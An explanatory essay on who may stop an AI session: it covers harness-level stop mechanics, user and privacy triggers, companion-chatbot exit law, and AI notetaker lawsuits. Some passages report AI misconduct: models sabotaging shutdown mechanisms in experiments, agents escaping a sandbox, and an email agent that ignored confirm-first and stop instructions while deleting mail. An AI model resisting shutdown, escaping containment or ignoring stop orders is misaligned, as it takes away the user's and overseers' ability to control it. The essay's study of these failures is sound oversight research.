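# Who should be able to shut down an AI session, and when: user, privacy and policy triggers compared

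## What stopping an AI session means

An AI session is one continuous run of an AI system for a particular person or task. It can be a chat, a voice call, or a stretch of work by an agent, which is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Each session has its own context, permissions and any work it has started. Several parties claim the right to stop a session: the user, employers, governments, and the companies whose software halts it on detecting sensitive data or a likely breach of their rules. Most of this is debated publicly under the term "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the term as a means for organisations to quickly shut down the processes they believe are contributing to an ongoing harm.

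In a hypothetical case, an AI agent is clearing a backlog of forty emails for the manager of a small clinic and has sent twelve replies. The manager notices that it is drafting a reply to a supplier the clinic is in a dispute with, and she wants it to stop. At the same moment, a privacy detector matches a patient's health number in an attachment the agent is about to forward. A policy classifier, a program that scores text for likely breaches of the provider's rules, has also flagged a draft asking all staff to confirm their passwords, because it resembles phishing. The manager's wish, the privacy match and the policy flag are each a reason to halt the session, and each concerns a different email.

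### Levels and degrees

Developers call the program that runs an agent its harness. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a loop in which the harness sends a request to the model, carries out any actions requested in the reply, returns the results to the model, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. Each request for an action is a tool call. An agent may also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of the job.

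A stop can apply at several levels of this structure. The smallest stop affects a single reply, as when the manager interrupts a draft and the session waits for her next message. A stop can also cancel one tool call, such as forwarding the attachment, while the rest of the backlog proceeds. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness in which the user or the host program can cancel a tool call, a sub-agent's background task, or a whole turn, which lasts from the user's message until control returns to the user.

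Ending the session goes further. For ordinary computer security, the US standards body NIST defines termination as ending every process in the user's session except those the user created to continue after it, a definition reproduced on the reference site STIGViewer. On that reading, a reply the manager had scheduled for Monday would still go out. Sub-agents need a separate provision. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes the tool descriptions of a coding harness in which one command closes an agent "and any open descendants" and another resumes a closed agent.

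A stop can also cover a whole account rather than a single run. *Session Termination*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's catalogue of security defences, covers forcefully ending all active sessions of a compromised account or device, so the manager would lose her other chats along with the email run. The widest stop removes a model from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all their users in June 2026 after an order from the US government.

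Stops also differ in severity. In a refusal, the model declines one request and the session continues. A pause suspends the work until someone resumes it. Narrowing permissions keeps the agent running with fewer abilities, so it might still read and draft but no longer send. Ending closes the session permanently, and a ban prevents the person or account from opening another. Software can enforce these distinctions. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security layer for AI assistants in which an operator can pause and resume a session as often as necessary, but a stopped session can never run again.

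In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of stopping at different levels and to different degrees. They ran a small smart-home service in which a planning agent supplied a device schedule with one corrupted entry, an assistant read the schedule, and a separate automation agent worked without it. When the alarm came fifteen seconds after the assistant began serving users, blocking the planner's faulty output still let through an average of 13 wrong lamp commands per run, as many as doing nothing. Stopping the planner's whole team protected the lamp by shutting the assistant down. Withdrawing only the assistant's permission to command devices stopped every wrong command and let it keep replying to users, although its replies still drew on the bad schedule.

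The designers tested their own system, with three agents, but the same trade-off arises in the mailbox. Removing the agent's ability to send email would deal with the suspected phishing, but it would do little for a manager who wants the agent out of the supplier correspondence altogether.

### Where a stop takes hold

A language model produces text. When an agent "sends an email", the model outputs a request in a set format, and the harness, the software that holds the mailbox credentials, carries it out. Joshi's rule for builders is that the model's "reply is a request, not a decision". Perez concludes that because the harness is conventional software, conventional measures can stop it whatever the model produces. Someone can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection.

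Telling the model to stop is a much weaker measure. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, covering more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, made most models more likely to resist. The situations were contrived, and the models tested, including GPT-5 and o3, now have successors. In a separate benchmark of benign, realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown roughly 16% of the time, which is still far too often for a control that people rely on when other safeguards have failed.

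Software enforcement works only if every action passes through the enforcing program and the agent cannot alter or bypass it. This layer failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox and reached the open internet.

### A session stop, step by step

When the manager presses Stop, the harness may receive only a keystroke, or a message that skips the queue and identifies her as the sender. The difference matters because a halt can come from three sources, and a keystroke doesn't include the reason for it.

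The harness then cancels generation. The half-written reply to the supplier must either disappear or stay on screen marked as partial. If the model was partway through writing a tool call, the fragment must not run.

A stop must also block tool calls that have not yet started. Checking for a stop once per cycle adds little overhead, but Joshi points out that a call can start between checks. The harness can prevent this by checking before every tool start and every new request to the model. It must also withdraw any approval request still on screen, or a late click on "Allow" will send the message anyway. A tool that is already running is harder to stop. The harness can kill its process, but the partial result is lost. Metere chose instead to have the agent's code check for a stop between actions, because forced termination can leave shared data half changed. With this approach, the stop doesn't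 take effect until the next check.

The key moment for an email is what *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) calls the commit point, after which the tool can no longer undo its action by itself. The twelve sent replies are past that point. Khan also writes that people assume a run will have no further effects once they have seen the stop confirmed. Khan tested six widely used agent frameworks against this assumption and similar ones about pausing, rejecting and resuming, and none satisfied them all.

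Someone may then revoke the credentials the harness uses to reach the mailbox. An ordinary press of Stop need not do this. Joshi's list of what it must achieve doesn't mention credentials, and the manager presumably wants the agent to have her mailbox again tomorrow. Revocation suits a suspected account takeover better. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that revocation guarantees only that the issuer no longer accepts one named token. Other credentials derived from that token may remain valid, as may work that another service has already accepted.

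Recalling delegated tasks is fairly simple inside one harness, which can stop its own sub-agents and record who stopped them. Across company boundaries, one side can only ask the other to stop. Zhan and colleagues compared the built-in controls of seven frameworks and protocols. Under A2A, a protocol agents use to hand work to one another, an operator cancels tasks one at a time and "success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, which connects models to outside tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Zhu and Wang treat an acknowledged cancellation only as evidence that the other end accepted or attempted the change, because the work may still continue.

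After a session stops, the log remains. In Joshi's design, the harness logs each call with side effects before the tool starts and each result before anyone sees it, so the manager can later find out which replies were sent. The log should also give a single reason why the turn ended, to distinguish a finished run from one that someone halted. Metere links each log entry to the previous one with a cryptographic hash, which exposes later tampering.

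A privacy stop complicates this, because the log may contain the patient's letter that triggered the stop. Deleting the log ends the exposure but also destroys the evidence. Metere's privacy scanner can replace matched passages above a chosen severity with a redaction mark, so a possible compromise is to keep the log entry and remove the data from it.

The record also affects what the model does if the manager resumes the session. Agentao returns a denied or cancelled call to the model with an instruction not to attempt the denied action by other means. Joshi considers it a fault if a call that was only awaiting approval at the time of the stop is returned to the model as denied, since nobody denied it. The manager objected to the supplier reply, so if the harness reports every waiting reply as forbidden, the agent will resume with a false account of what she wants.

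### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping look like an engineering problem when much of it is legal and institutional. *The Law of Stop* compares escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents on four questions: what a stop can reach, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. For the three kinds of session stop, the answers are roughly as follows.

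| Question | User stop | Privacy stop | Policy stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it reach? | Whatever the interface has a control for: usually a reply, a tool call or the session | Whatever passes through the detector, such as an outgoing attachment; sometimes the whole session | Anything the provider or deployer controls, up to the account |
| Who may order it? | The person using the session | Whoever set the condition: user, deployer or provider | The provider or deployer, through a rule written in advance |
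| On what evidence? | Her own judgement, with no threshold to meet | A match with a stated condition, such as a patient number | A classifier's score above a set threshold |
| Whose knowledge counts? | The user's, about what the task is for | That of the people who defined the condition; the patient usually has no say | The provider's, about misuse across many sessions; the user's mainly on appeal |

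In AI, the trigger for a stop, the authority to stop and the ability to carry it out often lie with different parties. With an escalator's emergency button, one passer-by sees the danger, has the right to act and presses the button. The trigger for the June 2026 withdrawal was a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, though Anthropic disputed that this justified a halt. The US Commerce Department claimed the authority, and Anthropic had the technical means. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so its stop was far wider than the government had ordered.

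Feldgoise and colleagues add that someone with technical control of a switch doesn't have to be the system's developer or owner. The clinic's mail company could cut off the agent's access even if it had no part in building the agent.

Authority to stop work can also be partial. Perez notes that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. A detector can have either kind of authority. The clinic's detector might block the forwarding outright, or it might warn the manager and let her decide whether to stop it. The same false match would halt the work in the first design but only briefly interrupt the manager in the second.

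A stop can also be both user-triggered and policy-triggered, because the first term refers to a person and the second to a kind of evidence, and somebody chose the policy. The provider wrote the rule on phishing. The clinic may have written the one on patient numbers, which would make that halt both a privacy stop and a policy stop. The manager could have capped the number of messages the agent may send, and an automatic halt at the cap would then carry out an order she gave in advance. If she presses Stop because the detector's warning has appeared on her screen, the authority is hers and the evidence came from the software.

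## The case for letting users stop the session

The case for a user stop starts with the idea that whoever has to live with what a session does should be able to end it. The emails in the clinic's backlog go out under the manager's name, so if the agent concedes a disputed invoice, she has to explain it to the supplier and the clinic's owners. The consequences can also be legal. Metere cites a 2024 Canadian ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as establishing that a company is liable for what its AI assistant tells people. The airline was liable in that case, and in the clinic the employer would probably be liable rather than the manager, which is one reason employers claim the right to stop sessions too.

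The manager also has information that no detector has. The draft to the supplier may be polite, accurate and free of personal data, and still be a mistake because of a phone call she took that morning. No rule written in advance would catch it, since nothing in the text is wrong. Perez describes a similar problem in an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a halt. Software can catch some of this. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. But someone had to define the violations first, and the manager can object to a draft without such a definition.

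Consent is another reason to let users stop the session. A user who lets an agent into her mailbox to clear a backlog can withdraw that permission at any time, and because it was hers to give, she owes nobody a reason. Asking for one also takes time and gives the software a chance to display objections while the agent carries on. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery, which Perez quotes, requires that the stop override all other functions and be "initiated by a single human action", whereas an "Are you sure?" box adds a second action.

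A user stop is also unlikely to make the kind of mistake a detector makes, because its condition is that the user wants the session to stop. She might press the button by accident or regret it later, and an impostor might press it in her name, but no evidence about the email could show that she was wrong about wanting to stop.

The main weakness of the user stop is that the user may not be paying attention. Perez cites research on human oversight which found that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. The user may also be too slow, as in one of Perez's scenarios, where an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. And a user stop doesn't help when the user is causing the harm, since someone running a phishing campaign won't use it. These are good reasons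 to add other triggers, but not to remove the user's. A better argument for limiting the user's power is that a stop can affect other people, and how much it affects them depends on what the user is stopping.

### Leaving a conversation and halting an agent

A user who wants to leave a chatbot conversation should be able to do so. Nobody else is waiting for the next reply, and the provider's interest in keeping her there is commercial. The right to leave can therefore be nearly absolute, taking effect at once, without conditions or any attempt to talk her out of it.

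Halting an agent that acts in a user's name is different because its actions reach other people. Staff may be waiting for the replies it was sending, and a half-finished booking may hold a slot that a patient needs. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whom Perez discusses, applies the law of principals and agents to AI. He puts termination first among the ways to enforce a principal's wishes, but warns that shutdown may be "costly or impractical" in high-stakes settings. Industrial safety law offers a precedent. When a US court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, the statute still allows the work to cease "in a safe and orderly manner". Applied to agents, this would mean the user never has to justify a halt but can't always dictate how the work winds down.

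It is easy to design a product that confuses ending the conversation with halting the agent. Closing a chat window ends the conversation on the manager's side, but an agent running on a server may go on answering her email. She may also want to halt the agent but stay in the conversation to ask what it has already sent. If closing the window also halts the agent, people who only meant to put their phone away will lose its work, but otherwise some people will believe they have stopped an agent that is still running. Separate controls with plain labels would avoid both problems.

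### The law on leaving

China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, contain the most explicit right to exit. Article 2, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies them to services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style for continuing emotional interaction. AI companions are an example.

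*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) summarises the exit provisions, Articles 19 and 20, together. Providers must offer convenient ways out, such as an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the provider must promptly stop the service and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A virtual partner that answers "goodnight" with a plea to stay would seem to breach this rule. Voice commands and keywords also matter for speakers and toys, which have no window to close.

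Article 18 of the same measures only requires reminders. Providers must show a pop-up saying that the content is AI-generated when a user shows signs of dependence, and a notice of time spent for every two consecutive hours of use. These reminders may prompt a user to leave, but Article 18 doesn't require the provider to let the user leave.

Providers must let users end a session, but they must also intervene when they detect a threat to life, such as an intention to commit suicide, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A provider can meet both duties by ending the chat as asked and still contacting that person. The fines are small for a large company. They can reach RMB 100,000 (about US$15,000) for serious cases or refusal to correct a breach, and double that where a breach endangers life or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order a provider to cease the service,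 which would harm a large company much more than the fines.

China's measures provide for users who want to leave a conversation. They exclude work assistants, customer service, education and research tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they don't cover users who want to halt an agent at work, such as the clinic's email agent.

US companion-chatbot statutes rely on reminders. New York's law, as enacted in 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, from the same year, requires operators to remind, every three hours, users they know to be minors to take a break. Neither statute, as enacted, gives users a right to exit like the one in the Chinese measures.

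In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan of Fudan University (辛, 2026) compares the New York and California legislation with a draft of the Chinese measures. Xin describes the American approach as a procedural defence built on individual choice. The user decides how far the relationship goes and bears the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach, according to Xin, starts from the user's vulnerability within the relationship. If that is right, the American approach leaves more to the user's choice but does less to protect her ability to leave, which is odd because leaving is the most basic choice she has. An American legislator might reply that users can simply close an app, which is usually true of a chat on a phone, but it is less obvious that a child can end a session with a voice device in the bedroom.

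The EU AI Act does require a stop button on high-risk systems, but it is for the deployer's human overseer rather than the user.

### Stop controls in agent products

There is little law on halting agents, so users depend on what developers build. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers thirty prominent general-purpose agents: twelve chat applications with tools, five browser agents and thirteen enterprise platforms. It has 45 fields for each product, including one on emergency stop and shutdown mechanisms.

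Twenty of the thirty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented stop option despite running autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The published summary does not classify the other six. Perez cites the Index as showing that developers disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features, but a count of twenty out of thirty does not support a claim that strong. The more serious problem is that a documented stop may cover much less than a user expects.

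How much control users have over stopping a session varies with the kind of product. Chat assistants mostly carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message, which gives the user a natural break between turns. According to the entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can pause or stop it at any time. By default, it also asks permission before editing files or running commands, unless the user switches on automatic approval.

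Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved once a task had started. In five of the thirty agents in the Index, users could not easily intervene until the run finished. Four browser agents asked for approval at risky steps such as payments and logins. Such approvals help with a purchase, but they would not help the manager, whose problem is an ordinary-looking reply to a supplier.

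On enterprise platforms, there may be no user present to stop the agent. A new email or a change in a database can start it, and in six of the products it could then work without any human involvement. HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. On some platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to halt them all or withdraw the deployment. If the clinic used one of these platforms, the manager could stop the supplier email only by also stopping the agent that sends appointment reminders, and she might not have permission to do that.

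These counts rest on documentation available up to the end of 2025, so they may miss stops that companies didn't document. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. The researchers also did not test whether any stop worked, so some documented stops may fail. The conference version of *The 2025 AI Agent Index* appeared in the 2026 proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, but its counts describe the market in late 2025, and several of the products have changed since.

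### The agent that kept deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), connected an agent to her email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people usually reach through messaging apps. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails anyway. PC Gamer (2026) quotes her 23 February post, which said she couldn't stop it from her phone: "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

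The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop and finally had to terminate it from the host computer. The database entry describes an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds were deleted. The story comes from Yue's own report, and she was well placed to see what happened on her screen but less able to establish why.

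Her explanation is that context compaction removed the instruction to ask first. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows long the harness condenses the earlier part into a summary. An approval rule that exists only in the conversation can be lost if the summary leaves it out. Summarising would not affect a rule in the harness that blocks a deletion until somebody clicks to allow it.

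The failed stop commands probably had a similar cause. If they arrived as chat messages, the model processed them as more text, and nothing outside the model enforced them. In a May 2026 comparison of AI assistants, Metere lists OpenClaw as having no stop for a human supervisor. His own modified version adds such controls and a buffer for rolling back actions. He is promoting a rival product, so his table needs some caution, but a missing remote stop would fit what Yue described.

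She stopped the agent because she could get to the Mac mini it was running on in time. Someone whose agent runs on a rented server can't do that, and would have to find the mail provider's settings and revoke the agent's access. To be worth much, a user stop has to work from wherever the user gives instructions and reach the harness directly.

### The button nobody pressed

Public transport has let ordinary people trigger stops for more than a century. Perez recounts a recent failure at Davis station, near Boston, where Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. The steps trapped him, and his shirt began to choke him. Station cameras recorded people walking past for over twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days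 later.

The button worked, anyone was allowed to press it, and it had the legally required signs. Afterwards, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders that they could stop escalators by pressing the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

That is encouraging, but it compares only one accident before the campaign with one after it. Riders may have learned as much from news of a death on that escalator as from the campaign, and different people were present each time. Still, people who have thought about a button beforehand are plausibly quicker to reach for it. Software developers could apply this with little effort by having new users stop a harmless task once before the agent gets access to anything important.

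Operators have sometimes hidden stop buttons on purpose. Washington's transit authority didn't publicise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. London's byelaws instead impose a fine for activating an emergency system without reasonable cause. Such a fine can be hard to enforce on an escalator, because everyone present can press the button and it may be impossible to find out who did.

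Little of this worry carries over to a personal AI session. Nobody falls down a staircase when the manager stops a session, and the log can record which account the stop came from. Developers have no good reason to hide the button in a menu, and it would make no sense to fine people for stopping their own assistant.

The comparison is weaker on why people fail to act. The riders at Davis were strangers to McCluskey, and each could assume that somebody else would help. The manager would probably act sooner, because the mailbox is her own and she may be the only person watching. But a bad email may be harder to notice than a man caught in an escalator, since it may sit several steps down in a log she has no reason to open.

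Anyone present can stop an escalator, but usually only the account holder can stop a software agent. Others it may harm, such as the supplier and the patient, have no stop control. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. There is a strong case for putting a plain switch on any physical equipment an agent controls, so that someone like this child could stop it.

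### The alarm that became a message

British railways moved away from letting passengers stop trains directly. In 1868, Parliament required railways to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew. On current carriages, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations the train keeps going and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. This is for the passengers' own safety, because they can get out at a platform but may not be able to in a tunnel.

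This arrangement depends on passengers knowing that somebody has heard them. In 2013 a motor fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm but couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear had spread because passengers "perceived little or no response" and could see no staff. Ten years later, at Clapham Common, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train that was partly in a tunnel. Investigators identified the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park as a possible underlying factor.

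According to Perez, the alarm worked as designed in both cases, and the failure lay in what surrounded it. The passengers reacted much as Yue did when she sent commands, saw the deletions continue, and went for the most drastic stop she could reach. An interface that shows "stop received", then "stopped", then a list of what had already gone out would give people less reason to force a shutdown, and would also let them see when they do need to.

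Railways accept the delay that a message adds partly because a false alarm affects everyone on board and the trains behind. The 1933 alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Misuse is still an offence, but it continues. The train operator Greater Anglia logged 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or roughly 19 minutes each. That count doesn't show what share of alarms are malicious, because it leaves out genuine ones. It also doesn't show how many more malicious alarms there would be without the penalty.

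Stopping a session that serves one person affects almost nobody else. The manager's stop may delay some replies, but that is a poor reason to treat her order as a request. The railway model suits shared agents better. If one employee's stop would halt a system that the whole clinic relies on, it may be sensible to send her request to an administrator who can see what else is running, as long as someone answers quickly and she can still stop anything going out under her own name.

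The railway message also goes to a driver, who is trained, has a duty to respond and is separate from the machinery that caused the alarm, whereas Yue's messages apparently went to the agent she was trying to stop. Older railway practice offers a better default for that situation. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver whose train set off a warning detonator on the rail had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. A harness that followed the same principle would halt on any message that looked like a stop order, then let the agent continue only after the user confirmed. It would sometimes halt when nobody meant it to, but for an agent tidying an inbox the delay would usually be a few minutes.

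## The case for stopping when a privacy condition is detected

The patient whose health number is in the clinic's attachment cannot stop the session, and she probably doesn't know that an agent is working through the manager's email. The provider's misuse rules won't help her either, because they are meant to catch people who use the system to do harm, and a manager whose agent forwards the wrong letter has been careless at worst.

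The best argument for a privacy stop is that the person exposed is often not the user but somebody else, such as a colleague on a transcribed call or an employee named in a spreadsheet. In October 2026, a federal court in California approved a $68 million settlement over claims that Google's voice devices had recorded people when nobody had said "Hey Google". National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!* reports that the settlement covers both users and members of their households, at roughly $2 to $10 each.

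Users can't always be relied on to protect these people. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the help page for its browser agent, warns that the agent's screenshots may capture private information about other people and strongly advises against using the agent on sites that contain such information. Almost any work mailbox contains it, so the clinic would have to give up the agent to follow the advice.

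Disclosure is also hard to reverse. Whoever reads the patient's letter will remember it even after deleting it, while holding it for the manager to check takes only a few minutes, so fairly weak evidence can justify a pause. That evidence doesn't justify ending the session, because the detector can find a health number but can't determine whether the patient would object, and she may be waiting for the letter to reach a specialist.

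### What the detector has to observe

"Privacy" covers several conditions, and the software needs different evidence for each.

| Condition | What the detector must observe | Can it run on the user's device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data in text | The text, checked for patterns such as card numbers or scored by a classifier | Yes, if the text passes through the device; an agent in the cloud needs the check there |
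| Sensitive data on screen | An image of the screen and the words in it | Yes |
| A financial or medical site | The web address, compared with a list | Yes, before the page loads |
| An unconsenting voice or face | Sound or video, plus a record of who has agreed | Partly: a device can notice a new voice, but the record of consent is usually elsewhere |
| A change of location | Satellite position or network address | Yes |
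| A change of user | A screen lock, a new login, or a failed fingerprint or face check | Yes |
| Withdrawn consent | A click, a spoken request or a changed entry in a consent record | Yes for a click or a spoken phrase; a withdrawal by email reaches the company first |

A change of location matters because recording laws differ. A call that one person may lawfully record at home may require everyone's consent across a state line. A change of user matters on shared equipment. If a manager leaves a tablet at reception with the agent running, the next person to pick it up can access her mailbox.

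Consent is the hardest condition to detect. A microphone can pick up a fourth voice in a three-person meeting, but the sound doesn't show whether that person agreed to be recorded. Software could compare the voice with stored profiles of people who did agree. But in Illinois a voiceprint is a biometric identifier, and a company needs notice and consent before it collects one. National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* puts the damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. A company that took every stranger's voiceprint to check for consent could therefore violate this law while trying to comply with another privacy law. It could instead check the participant list against a record of each person's answer, but this would miss a colleague sitting next to someone's speakerphone.

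### Browser agents on sensitive sites

Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google's agent in Chrome needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. The browser checks the address against a list, so this pause doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Google's commitment is weaker for sending messages and making payments, where Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". The user can override any of these pauses by approving the step, and can stop the whole task at any time.

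Anthropic's browser agent also asks permission before it uses financial sites. The agent is off by default for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. An account owner can turn it on, but it still can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default. This block would suit the clinic better than a prompt, since the manager couldn't click past it in a hurry.

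According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in its Atlas browser paused on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, telling users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to save their open tabs before 9 August 2026.

OpenAI's current cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can keep working after the user turns off her phone. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the agent asks permission before visiting each new website, though the user can loosen this setting until it never asks. The agent is still supposed to ask before making a payment or booking, but the page describes no separate pause for banks or medical sites. A rule that the user must watch the agent is hard to reconcile with a product people use so that they can leave it working on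 its own.

All of these controls pause the agent without ending the session. They also protect the user much better than anyone else, because the user usually decides whether to continue. If the manager approves a visit to a patient portal, the pause has helped the patient only by giving the manager a chance to think about her first.

A check just before disclosure would help the patient more. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a confirmation step immediately before the app sends sensitive information, even to a website the user has already approved. The app explains what it will send, where and why. The manager would then decide whether to send this letter to this recipient, a question she can answer.

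### Recall's filter

Microsoft's Recall takes frequent screenshots on a Windows PC so that the user can search them later. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* says that Recall's sensitive-information filter is on by default and runs on the device. When the filter detects potentially sensitive information, Recall doesn't save that screenshot.

Recall filters screenshots but does not end the session, so it can save the next screenshot if nothing in it triggers the filter. The user can add apps and websites to the filter or turn off the sensitive-information filter, after confirming her identity with Windows Hello, the system's sign-in check. Someone whose message or face appears on her screen cannot control what Recall filters or saves.

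Microsoft acknowledges gaps in the website filter. The filter applies to the tab in the foreground, so a post from a filtered site can still appear in a screenshot if a news article embeds it. In The Register's *Tested* (2025), a reporter found that the sensitive-information filter still failed in many cases to keep out details such as credit card numbers. It usually worked when telltale keywords were on the screen, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*.

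That was one reporter's test of a 2025 version, and Microsoft may have improved the filter since. But if detection relies on labels, it will work better on a payment form than on a doctor's letter, where the most sensitive sentence may contain no number or keyword.

### Asking a notetaker to stop

An AI notetaker records or transcribes a meeting and usually writes a summary afterwards. The person whose privacy is at risk is often in the meeting and can ask for it to stop. The law firm MoFo notes that some systems let only the host or the subscriber manage the notetaker, while others let every participant pause or stop the transcription. In the first kind, a participant who objects has to ask the host, and the notetaker may keep transcribing, including the objection, until the host acts.

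Corporate lawyers have begun ejecting AI notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). This lets them act without waiting for a better control. It fully stops the ejected notetaker, but leaves everyone without its notes.

Participants can ask for an AI notetaker to be stopped only if they know it is running. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe a lawsuit against Granola, whose product allegedly takes audio directly from the user's microphone and speakers without sending a visible bot into the meeting. According to the complaint, Granola markets this as an advantage, and although the product can post a notice in the meeting chat, the customer has to switch this on. If the complaint is right, the other participants don't know there is anything to stop, and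 the person who could tell them has chosen a product that doesn't notify them by default.

### Consent, objection and recording law

The laws that people usually invoke against notetakers make it unlawful to continue in certain circumstances. None of them requires software to detect a privacy condition and stop by itself, so the company has to work out how to comply.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether a company must stop when a person asks depends on its legal basis for using the data. If it relies on consent, Article 7(3) lets a person withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful. A notetaker that starts when each participant clicks "Accept" should therefore offer each of them an equally simple way to withdraw. Recording a participant after they withdraw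 requires another legal basis, so in practice the company has to stop quickly.

Many employers prefer to rely on their "legitimate interests" rather than consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Article 21 then gives a participant a right to object, but it is weaker than the right to withdraw consent. She has to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company may continue if it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or if it needs the data for legal claims. (The right to object to direct marketing is absolute.) While the company considers whether its grounds override hers, Article 18 lets her demand that it restrict its use of the data, which is the nearest thing in the GDPR to a pause. The company generally has a month to tell her what it has done, which may be soon enough for a customer database but is too slow for meetings,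 since most end within the hour.

US law focuses more on whether the recording was lawful in the first place. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows recording if one party to the conversation consents, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or tort. Several states are stricter. Section 632 of California's Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties, and section 632.7 applies an all-party rule to certain calls on mobile and cordless phones. A company can comply by asking everyone first and not recording if anyone refuses. Section 632 doesn't specify what happens when a person consents and then withdraws that consent during the conversation, but stopping is plainly the safer course.

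The lawsuit against Otter, whose bot joins meetings as a participant, is the furthest along of those against notetakers. Seven plaintiffs from California, Illinois and Washington allege that Otter recorded them without everyone's consent and used the recordings to train its models. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main federal and Californian wiretap claims and the Illinois biometric claims to proceed. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but gave the plaintiffs permission to amend, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

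Otter had argued that its bot was simply the host's recording tool, and an earlier ruling, *Graham v. Noom*, had accepted that argument for another company's software. National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?* explains that Lee treated Otter differently because it allegedly kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes. The article's full title says the court "holds" Otter to be an eavesdropper, which is too strong, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be enough if true.

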